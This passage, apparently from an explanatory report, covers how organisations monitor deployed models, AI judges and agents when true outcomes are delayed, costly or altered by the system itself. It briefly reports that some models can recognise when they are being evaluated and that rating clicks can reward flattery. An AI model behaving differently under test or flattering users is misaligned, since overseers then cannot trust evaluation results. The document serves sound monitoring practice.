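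In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) weigh whether to require a readmission model to perform well for every group or only on average. Follow-up visits prompted by the model's scores further complicate monitoring. The requirement for every group is more sensitive to change, but they say it is unclear how much power a test would have after accounting for many groups. Dolin and colleagues suggest controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. This is less strict than trying to prevent any false alarm, and it suits a company that can investigate several alarms and accept that a few will be false.

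Investigating alarms gives some idea of how many are worth raising. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, reviewed 154 alerts that England's health care regulator had asked hospitals to investigate. In 69% of them, the hospital found care that it could improve, and in 25% it thought failings might have affected patients. The 69% figure is hard to interpret because a careful review might also find something to improve in a hospital that had no alert.

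An improvement after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was right. Groups often cross a threshold partly because of bad luck, which tends not to last, an effect known as *regression to the mean*. In the groups that triggered Imperial College's alerts, average monthly deaths fell from 3.77 in the three months up to the alert to 2.49 in the next three, although hospitals usually received the letter only about three months after the alert. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves, but chance probably explains part of the fall. The cases that trigger an alarm tend to exaggerate the problem, so the support company should use cases that arrived after the alarm to estimate the size of a decline.

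## What can be done when the true result is known late or never?

The methods in the previous section work only once labels arrive. If the support assistant got worse on 1 June, the first complete 14-day labels would be ready on 15 June, and a CUSUM monitor that needed another nine or ten days of cases would raise its alarm around 24 June. By then the assistant would have handled about 8,000 more conversations. Lenders wait much longer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes models that predict whether a customer will default, which usually means missing three payments within 12 months. A lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default.

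Some labels never arrive. For example, a customer whose problem comes back may go to a competitor without telling anyone. In medicine, a label often exists only if someone pays an expert to produce it. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that doing this regularly can cost too much. Most monitoring of AI in radiology still relies on occasional reviews of small, hand-labelled samples, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*.

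The labels that do arrive may come from an unrepresentative set of cases. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. (Separately, a nurse's call can change the label itself.) Suppose the support company surveys 10,000 customers in January, when the true success rate is 80%. If 10% of customers whose problem was solved reply, and 30% of those whose problem wasn't, the survey shows 800 successes and 600 failures, a success rate of 57%. By June the true rate is 70%, and customers with unsolved problems have lost patience with surveys, so only 10% of them reply. A survey of the same size now shows 700 successes and 300 failures, so the measured rate has risen by 13 points even though the true rate has fallen by 10.

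### Watching the inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so many organisations monitor them for drift. Banks commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's current share with its share in the baseline:

*PSI = sum over groups of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)*

In one simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of loan applicants with no credit card from another provider fell from 50% to 30%, and the share with one such card rose from 30% to 50%. Two smaller groups stayed the same and add nothing to the index, which is

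*(0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) = 0.102 + 0.102 = 0.20*

By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. These thresholds don't measure harm because the formula doesn't include results. In this simulation, the applicants' average default risk fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%, because they had also made fewer credit enquiries, which lowered their risk. In another simulation, six characteristics each shifted by about five percentage points. The index for each stayed well below 0.1, but the average risk rose to 10.67%. The index for another characteristic, which hadn't changed, was infinite because a few applicants fell into a previously empty group.

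Even the rise to 10.67% doesn't mean that the lender's model was wrong, since it may have predicted the higher risk correctly. Du Pisanie and colleagues conclude that none of the measures they reviewed shows how a change affects the model's overall result. The same is true at the support company. If the share of simple problems rises from 75% to 90%, the index is 0.16 whether the assistant still solves 90% of simple problems and 50% of difficult ones or those rates have dropped to 84% and 44%.

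The thresholds also don't account for sample size. With ten equal groups and 100 new cases, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 more than a third of the time, but with 10,000 cases this almost never happens. A significance test does account for sample size, but with large samples it can flag very small shifts. In one example with 100,000 customers, a standard test rejected stability when the share of men rose from 50% to 50.5%.

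A large shift in the data can also leave a model's average performance nearly unchanged. Kore and colleagues studied a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions, using 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their drift detector, which compared both the images and the model's outputs, reacted to the start of the first wave and, with a delay, to its end. The model's average ability to separate patients with and without each condition stayed about the same, though the average could hide a decline for one of the conditions.

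The opposite case, where results get worse but inputs stay the same, is more dangerous. Guan and colleagues give the example of updated clinical guidelines, which can change the correct diagnosis for the same patient data. Something similar happens when the support company shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly conversations are about returns, and the assistant, which still promises 30 days, now solves 30% of them instead of 80%. The overall success rate drops from 80% to 70%. Customers are asking the same questions as before, so no measure of input drift detects the drop.

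### Comparing several models' answers

Disagreement between models is more closely related to errors than input drift is. Models that fit the old data equally well will mostly agree on familiar cases, but they are more likely to differ on unfamiliar ones, where the old data don't determine the answer.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a method called D3M. It has three steps:

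1. *Train.* Developers give the model a final layer that represents a range of plausible models instead of just one.
2. *Calibrate.* They repeatedly sample cases from the original period that the model didn't train on. For each sample, they draw many alternative sets of predictions, compare each set with the model's normal predictions, and record the highest rate of disagreement.
3. *Deploy.* They calculate the same figure for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. If it is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded values, the monitor raises an alarm.

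If nothing has changed, about 5% of batches will cause a false alarm. The monitor doesn't need the training data after deployment, which is useful when those data are patient records.

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches every model fitting the old data well, whereas D3M itself draws a random selection. The guarantees also assume that there are only two possible results and that the relation between inputs and results hasn't changed. Under those conditions, and with enough training data, harmless shifts cause false alarms at close to the chosen rate. With enough new cases, the method also detects harmful shifts that raise the highest rate of disagreement. Some harmful shifts don't raise it, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting these is at most roughly the false alarm rate, however many cases arrive. A more accurate original model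 makes such shifts less likely.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year, its performance hardly declined, and D3M raised few false alarms. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups. D3M detected the clear drop in performance, but so did all the methods they compared it with. The main evidence in D3M's favour is therefore the low number of false alarms in the first test.

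Its results on small batches were erratic. With 50 cases at a time, it detected a known deterioration 99% of the time in images of lymph node tissue but only 69% of the time in heart disease data, where the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

D3M has to be built into the model from the start, which rules out most commercial products. Fang and colleagues worked around this by training five separate models to detect brain bleeds and counting how many agreed with the deployed model. When the deployed model reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy overall. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit. Training the five models also requires labelled scans, so a hospital with few labels may not be able to use the method.

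None of this would help with the returns policy. Five models that had learned from January's correct answers would all agree on 30 days.

### Predicting the errors

Another approach is to estimate the model's accuracy from its own confidence, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) do in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the model was right in 80% of the old cases, they find the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceeded. If only 72% of the new cases exceed that level, they estimate the new accuracy at 72%. In their experiments, mainly on images, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

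Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. Such predictions are usually poor, and in one set of tests they explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. The researchers therefore track how many new cases have a predicted error above a cut-off, instead of averaging the predictions. They use old labelled cases to choose a cut-off above which most cases do have large errors.

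Suppose that in January the second model flags 20% of the assistant's conversations, and labels later show that 16% of all conversations were flagged correctly as failures and 4% were false flags. In June it flags 27%. If false flags still make up at most 4% of conversations, at least 23% are real failures. That exceeds the alarm threshold of 21%, which is January's 16% plus a tolerance of five points, so the monitor would raise an alarm once the sample was large enough to rule out chance. To decide when it is large enough, the monitor uses the same kind of continuously valid bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

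The guarantee against false alarms depends on that condition. If the assistant starts writing in a style that the second model wrongly associates with failure, false flags will rise and the alarm may be false. The monitor is also not guaranteed to detect a real decline.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on artificial shifts in four datasets. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The researchers then trained models on US census data to predict income in one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. On these natural shifts, only 2% of the method's alarms were false, but it missed more than half of the harmful shifts.

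### What inputs alone cannot reveal

All these methods assume that something has stayed the same, and Garg and colleagues proved that they have to. Complete knowledge of the old inputs and results, and of the new inputs, is not enough to determine a model's accuracy on the new cases. That also requires assumptions that leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their results.

The readmission model shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are frail, and 30% of frail patients and 10% of the others return within 30 days, for an overall rate of 20%. The share of frail patients then rises to 60%. If each group's risk is unchanged (input drift), the overall rate is now

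*0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%*

But perhaps readmission itself has become more common (frequency drift), while frail patients still make up 75% of those who return and about 44% of those who don't. In that case, a frail share of 60% implies a readmission rate of 52%. Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions, and the patient records at discharge look the same in both cases.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled cases give a more precise picture of the inputs but can't show which of the possible relations produced the results. If only the relation between inputs and results has changed, as with the returns policy, no method can detect the change from inputs alone unless it assumes something that links the two.

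Label-free monitors are still useful as early warnings. Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for new labels. This saves money, but a hospital that labels cases only after an alarm will miss every decline that doesn't trigger one.

### A few labels and many predictions

A company that can afford some labels can combine them with cheap automatic grades. Suppose an AI judge grades all 10,000 of the month's conversations and marks 82% as resolved. People also grade a random 300 of them:

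| | People: resolved | People: not resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge: resolved | 219 | 30 | 249 (83%) |
| AI judge: not resolved | 9 | 42 | 51 |
| Total | 228 (76%) | 72 | 300 |

On these 300 the judge is seven points too generous. *Prediction-powered inference* subtracts that bias from the judge's overall figure:

*corrected rate = 82% − (83% − 76%) = 75%*

The raw 82% looks like an improvement on January's 80%. The corrected figure is right at the limit of what the company tolerates.

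*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate:

*judge's rate × (1 − judge's rate) ÷ number of automatic grades + (disagreement rate − bias²) ÷ number of human grades*

The judge and the people disagree on 39 of the 300 cases, or 13%, so the standard error is

*√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 10,000 + (0.13 − 0.07²) ÷ 300) = 0.021, or 2.1 points*

The 300 human grades alone would give an estimate of 76% with a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding 10,000 automatic grades therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 120 human grades would.

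The gain is modest because the company still has to estimate the judge's bias from 300 cases. That estimate accounts for almost all the remaining uncertainty, which only more human grades or a judge that agrees with people more often can reduce. The automatic grades contribute only 0.4 points of uncertainty, so a million more would hardly help. If the judge disagreed with people in more than about 18% of cases, this correction would be less precise than the human grades alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses a different correction, also finds that a corrected judge beats human grading only under some conditions.

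An 87% agreement rate is only 11 points higher than the 76% that a judge would get by marking every conversation as resolved. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends checking the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in this example scores 0.38. Giving its grades about 70% weight instead of full weight would reduce the standard error slightly further, to 2.0 points.

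Zhang and colleagues' prediction-powered risk monitor applies this correction continuously. At each step, it computes the average loss (for the support company, the failure rate) from the automatic grades and adds the average difference between the true and automatic results on the labelled cases. It then averages these corrected figures over all steps so far. The alarm rule is the one from Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with corrected figures for both the current and the baseline risk.

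The limit on false alarms holds however bad the automatic grades are, because the true labels correct for their bias. Bad grades only delay the alarm. The language-model experiment described earlier used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. The alarm came after an average of 509 steps when a small model supplied the missing labels, and after 450 when the much stronger GPT-4.1 did. Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came 170 steps after errors had passed their limit.

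In a test with increasingly noisy images, errors passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A third monitor, which used no labels, never raised an alarm. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many companies would accept. A stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

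### A continuing random audit

The support company can't measure the judge's bias once and reuse the figure. If the judge's scores were two points too high in January, the company might subtract two points from June's 82%, get 80% and conclude that nothing has changed, when the correct figure is 75%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result for comparisons between models. The rate of human sampling could shrink towards zero only if the judge were perfect.

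The company therefore needs a small random audit for as long as the assistant runs. A computer should select cases as they come in, before anyone knows how they will turn out. Every conversation, including those passed to human staff, should have a known chance of selection. The company should keep a separate count of complaints and cases that triggered an alarm.

The company should follow each audited case to its real outcome, because grades from people who read the transcript are only another proxy. After 14 days, it should check all its contact records for the audited customers, call or write to them, and keep trying to reach those who don't reply. If it reaches 240 of 300 customers and 182 of them report no further trouble, the success rate among those it reached is 76%. The rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 61% to 81%, depending on what happened to the other 60.

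The size of the audit depends on the decline the company wants to detect. If the company knows its January rate exactly and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, auditing about 420 outcomes a month would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in a single check. A judge as good as the one above would reduce this number to about 300, provided it predicts the 14-day outcome as well as it predicts human grades. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a general method for such calculations. It also advises against replacing human ratings with automatic ones in areas such as safety and mental health.

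An audit needs extra cases from small groups. A random sample of 300 conversations would include only about 30 in Spanish, giving a standard error of nearly nine points for that group. If the company audits 150 conversations in each language instead, the Spanish standard error drops to about four points, while that of the overall rate rises only from 2.3 to 2.7. To calculate the overall rate, the company must then weight each language by its real share of conversations. With the earlier rates of 85% in English and 35% in Spanish, a simple average would give 60% instead of 80%. The weights must also be kept current, because Kore and colleagues warn that an audit that doesn't adapt to changes in the population can give invalid results.

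The audited cases must also stay out of the training data for both the assistant and the judge. If the judge has learned the audited answers, it will match people's judgments more often on those cases than on the rest, and the company will subtract too little bias. Arawjo observes that tools built around AI judges rarely separate the cases used to tune a judge from those used to check it.

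## How are chatbots and AI agents tracked when there is no single right answer?

The random audit shows the support company how many problems stay solved, but its results arrive two weeks late and don't show what went wrong. To find out, the company has to examine the conversations, where dozens of differently worded answers may be acceptable. It can use fixed test cases, grades from an AI judge, customers' ratings and records of how people use the assistant. All of these can become misleading over time.

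### Rerunning the same tests

Suppose the company sends the same 200 past problems to the live assistant every night. Each problem has a few checks instead of a model answer. For example, one check is whether the reply states the correct returns period, and another is whether the assistant looks up the order before promising a refund. Because the problems never change, a lower score can't be the result of harder problems.

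A change in a chatbot's answers can come from chance, however. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the next day its function failed one. The researchers suspected a silent change to the supplier's infrastructure. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, though, so one failure is weak evidence, and the company first needs to know how often the assistant's answers differ when nothing has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same opinion-survey questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than chance would explain.

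A total score can also hide changes that cancel out. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between its March and June versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of answers could have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right. The company should check which cases changed as well as the score.

The tests also go out of date. When the returns period drops from 30 days to 14, an assistant that gives the new period fails the old test, which is easy to notice. Gaps in what the tests cover are harder to spot. Suppose a product launched in March accounts for 20% of June's questions, and the assistant answers 40% of those acceptably, compared with 90% of all others. Its overall rate of acceptable answers is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, but it would still score 90% on the January tests, which don't cover the new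 product. The company can keep a fixed core of old cases for comparison, add recent ones every month, and score the two groups separately.

Some models can detect when they are being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues note, so good test results may not carry over to real use. Test cases are harder to recognise if they use customers' actual wording and arrive through the normal chat channel. The company can also compare test results with grades for similar real conversations. If the assistant does much better on the tests, it may be recognising them, or the tests may be too easy.

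### How an AI judge grades

Grading thousands of real conversations usually requires an AI judge. The judge receives the conversation, the relevant company policy and a rubric (written grading criteria), and gives a grade, often with reasons. Its answers are easier to compare with people's judgments when the question is narrow, such as whether the reply states the current returns period, than when it has to rate helpfulness from 1 to 10.

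LLM judges differ greatly in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two models' essay grades correlated equally well with human grades but differed from each other by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A judge's 80% therefore isn't necessarily comparable with a person's 80%, even when their grades correlate well. Judges also show a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the grades for separate qualities. Grading each quality in a separate request halved this effect in one test. Averaging several grades from the same judge gives a more stable result but doesn't remove the bias.

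Irrelevant text can influence a judge too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave judges research proposals with official-sounding lists of defects from other proposals. Every judge graded sound proposals lower when shown these lists. They also cite evidence that a judge may favour text from a related model, which is a reason not to let an assistant's own model grade its work.

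### When the judge changes

If the company replaces its judge with a newer model, the grades may shift even though the assistant hasn't changed. Zhang and Yang found that a newer judge can be stricter or more lenient, contrary to the common belief that newer judges are stricter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a set of 48 proposals, but a newer version of Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor by about 0.3.

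Tracking only the average score can miss changes in how a model grades. A newer Gemma model graded weak proposals much more strictly than its predecessor and strong ones more leniently, so the average barely moved. A newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so someone who read a few of its explanations probably wouldn't have noticed a problem.

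Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each of these faults. If all grades move by a similar amount, the company can adjust the scale. If the order of cases changes, no formula can convert the old grades into new ones, because two cases with the same old grade may have different new grades. The company then has to regrade its January conversations with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same grade, the company shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose auditing about 200 grading requests to identify the fault before the company starts using the new judge.

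*Pinning* the judge, which means requesting a specific dated version, prevents planned upgrades from changing the grades. However, *LLM Judges as Raters* lost access to one model version in the middle of its study. Even while a version is available, its behaviour may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly a judge's grades influence agents that adapt to them. With the same dated version of GPT-4o as judge, the effect was large in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper infers that the model was updated without notice, which is plausible, but a result of exactly zero every time could also come from an undetected fault in the experiment.

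Even a judge that stays the same can come to agree less with people as the cases or the application's policies change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls *judge drift*. For example, if a company changes its 30-day returns period but doesn't update the judge's rubric, the judge will mark down correct answers about the new period.

### Human-graded anchor cases

An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of old cases that people have graded. The current judge regrades them at regular intervals. Neither the cases nor the human grades change, so a lasting shift in the judge's grades must come from the judge.

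Suppose the judge passes 82% of live conversations and 160 of 200 anchors in January, then 75% of live conversations and 146 of the same 200 anchors in June. The judge has become seven points stricter on identical cases, enough to account for the assistant's entire apparent decline. The assistant may still have changed, because the judge's shift may be larger or smaller on current conversations. Zhang and Yang, for example, found a gap of 0.45 standard deviations between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but 0.73 on a wider pool of proposals.

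Li tested how many anchors such a check needs, using replayed datasets instead of a live service. With 200 anchors and one regrade after every five new cases, the monitor detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. The typical delay was about 500 cases. With 50 anchors and one regrade after every 20 cases, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

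Too few anchors can also lead a company to blame the system when the judge has changed. When Li made the judge abruptly stricter, the sparse version of the monitor attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the lower grades set off the system's alarm before the judge had regraded enough anchors to reveal the cause. Regrading more often and waiting before assigning blame both help. With 200 anchors and a wait of 300 cases, the monitor correctly identified a real change to a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. The system had also got worse in half of those runs, but the monitor reported only the judge, so the company would still have to check the system after repairing the judge.

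Smaller anchor sets can work when the shifts are large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one upgrade moved grades by up to 13% of the scale, and a check with 20 essays caught four of the study's five shifts.

Even with anchors, people still need to grade current cases regularly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that uses a judge to check the explanations attached to its recommendations. Each week, people grade about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer items. The service accepts the judge as long as it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. The judge met this standard throughout a large online trial, but the reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement figures did not show, including gaps in the rubric. The support company can use its continuing audit in the same way.

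### User ratings

Like survey replies, ratings come only from customers who choose to give them, and a small product change can affect who responds. Suppose the assistant satisfies 8,000 of 10,000 customers. If 2% of the satisfied customers click thumbs-up and 4% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the company receives 160 positive ratings and 80 negative ones, or 67% positive. The company then adds a pop-up that asks for a rating whenever the assistant marks a problem as solved. If this makes satisfied customers three times as likely to respond and has no effect on dissatisfied ones, the company receives 480 positive ratings and still 80 negative ones. The score rises to 86%, although the assistant has not improved.

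Customers also often click before they can know whether an answer was true. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the returns period is 30 days, the customer may click thumbs-up and discover the mistake only when the shop refuses the parcel. Clicks can also reward flattery, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed. The random audit's 14-day follow-up avoids these problems if enough customers reply.

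### Traces of use

People also reveal what they think of an answer by what they do next. These traces cover far more conversations than ratings do, but most of them are ambiguous:

| Trace | Possible failure | Innocent explanation | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer repeats a request | The first answer was wrong | The customer wanted another option | How the second request differs |
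| Customer leaves mid-chat | The customer gave up | The customer had the answer | Whether the customer phones later |
| Employee edits a draft | The draft contained a mistake | The employee prefers another style | Whether facts or only wording changed |
| Customer reopens a case | The problem came back | The customer had a new question | Whether it is the same problem |

The meaning of a trace can change as people get used to a system. Suppose the assistant also drafts emails for human staff, who edit 40% of drafts in January and 20% in June. The drafts may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading them carefully. To find out, the company has someone else review a sample of unedited drafts, and finds mistakes in 5% of January's and 10% of June's. The share of all drafts that went out unedited with a mistake rose from 3% (60% × 5%) to 8% (80% × 10%), even though the drop in editing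 looked like an improvement.

### Agents: the result, the path and what happens later

An agent takes actions as well as giving answers, so its final message is poor evidence of what it did. If the agent writes that it has refunded an order, the company should check the *final state*, here the entry in the payment system.

The *path* is the sequence of steps in the agent's log. Naveed and colleagues note that the log can also reveal partly completed tasks and invalid inputs to tools. Several paths may be acceptable, so the company shouldn't require every agent to follow the same one. It can instead check that a few required steps occur, such as confirming the customer's identity before a refund, and that a few prohibited ones don't, such as issuing the same refund twice. The company should also track the number of steps by type of problem, because an agent that needs twice as many steps for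 the same kind of case may be working less well even if it still finishes.

Some *consequences* appear only later. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up its pages. On 3 March, the agent changes the code to store prices in memory instead of looking them up each time. All 240 tests pass, and an engineer approves the change. On 2 April, the shop raises its prices but customers still see the old ones, so an engineer reverts the change. The final state looked good in March because no test involved a price change. The path contained a clue, since the agent had removed the step that refreshed prices without opening the file that explained that step.

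The shop can track the share of the agent's changes that engineers revert within 60 days, but it has to follow each month's changes as a group. Suppose the agent makes 100 changes in March and 200 in April, and engineers revert 10% of each month's changes a month later. The 10 reverts in April are all of March's changes, so dividing them by April's 200 changes gives 5%, half the true rate. The shop should also record why engineers reverted each change, since some reverts have nothing to do with quality, and review some of the changes that survived, since bad code can go unnoticed.

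### Behaviour, capability and outcome

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study by Chen and colleagues seemed to confirm it. They gave 50 programming problems to GPT-4 and submitted its answers to an automatic checker. The share of answers that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

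The programming results dropped because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed all text that wasn't code, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised the paper's first version for not checking whether the code was correct.

It also criticised the test questions, which in the first version were 500 numbers, all of them prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so neither was solving the problem. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, which still showed a large decline. The results probably disagree because the critics excluded numbers with small factors, while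 the revised test included easy composites, such as even numbers, that the March model could recognise. The June model had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

A change in behaviour, a loss of capability and a worse outcome are different findings, and the programming results show that one can occur without the others. GPT-4's behaviour changed when it began adding formatting. Its capability on these problems didn't decline, since more of its code was correct. The outcome depended on how the code was used. Software that ran the answers directly would have broken, while a programmer copying code from a chat window would have got a working program more often. At the support company, comparing replies to the same prompts reveals a change in behaviour, and trying different instructions can show whether the assistant can still do the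 task, but only the 14-day labels show whether customers are worse off.

### Is the supplier still serving the same model?

Newer methods can detect changes in behaviour cheaply. In the hourly tests described at the start, Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of possible next words, at an estimated cost of $0.14 per endpoint per year. They found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method works only where the supplier reveals these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did so.

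*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the words the model outputs. The method looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even with randomness at its lowest setting. A tiny change to the model makes one word more likely, and the other stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of them, the supplier had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

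For an open-weight model, a customer can also run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the supplier's, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest supplier could recognise test requests and send only those to the advertised model. Zhu and colleagues designed their test requests to be hard to tell from ordinary ones.

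An unchanged name is weak evidence that a model has stayed the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine model developers it examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model covered by the published safety evaluation. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents.

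The servers behind a model can also change often while its dated name stays the same. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to OpenAI models for two months and recorded the "fingerprint" that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. They recorded between 37 and 163 different fingerprints for each of the four dated model names. The configuration therefore kept changing, but the fingerprints don't show whether the answers changed too. A company that treated every new fingerprint as a new model would have to investigate constantly.

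An alarm from one of the behavioural tests is a better reason to rerun the 200 test problems and regrade the anchors. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because both of Chauvin's methods normally check only the first word of a reply and could miss a change that makes the assistant end its answers too soon.

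## What if the system changes the outcomes it is judged by?

Even labels that are complete and arrive on time can mislead a hospital, because it uses the readmission model's scores to prevent the readmissions the model predicts. Suppose the model flags 100 patients as high-risk, and 40 of them would return within 30 days if nobody intervened. A nurse calls all 100, and the calls prevent half of those returns, so only 20 patients come back. The model's apparent precision (the share of its flags that prove correct) falls from 40% to 20%, although it predicts as well as before.

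*Performativity* is the effect of a system's predictions on the outcomes it predicts. Feng and colleagues call this medical form *interfering medical interventions*. Performativity distorts other measures too. Suppose 60 of the 900 unflagged patients also return. Without the calls, 100 patients would have returned and the model would have flagged 40 of them, a sensitivity of 40%. With the calls, 80 return and the model has flagged 20 of them, a sensitivity of 25%. However, 840 of the 900 unflagged patients stay out of hospital in both cases. The hospital can track that share without correction, as long as the flags don't draw nurses away from unflagged patients.

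A predictive model can appear less accurate when staff act on its warnings and prevent the events it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed this with a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They kept the model's predictions unchanged and edited the patient records to simulate treatments that prevented the predicted events. As these treatments became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A hospital that relied on such a figure might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent deterioration.

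The distortion arises when an organisation judges a prediction by whether it comes true. The support assistant's 14-day labels don't have this problem, because they record a result the assistant is supposed to bring about.

### Retraining on altered records

A hospital whose model seems to have lost half its precision may retrain it on recent records. In those records, only 20% of patients like the 100 flagged ones returned, so the new model predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If nurses call only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they stop calling this group, and 40 of the 100 return. The next retraining raises the predicted risk back to 40%, and the calls resume.

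Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining can end in this kind of alternation between two values, even if every new model fits its data perfectly. Under other conditions, the scores settle at a level that includes their own effect. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, it might settle at 30%. The patient then gets milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for, and the risk stays at 30%, so the score is accurate by the usual measures.

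Adding the nurse's call as a model input doesn't reliably solve the problem. Nurses tend to call patients who seem sicker, so the model may treat a call as a sign of danger and raise the predicted risk. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can widen the gap between predictions and results.

### Predictions that make themselves true

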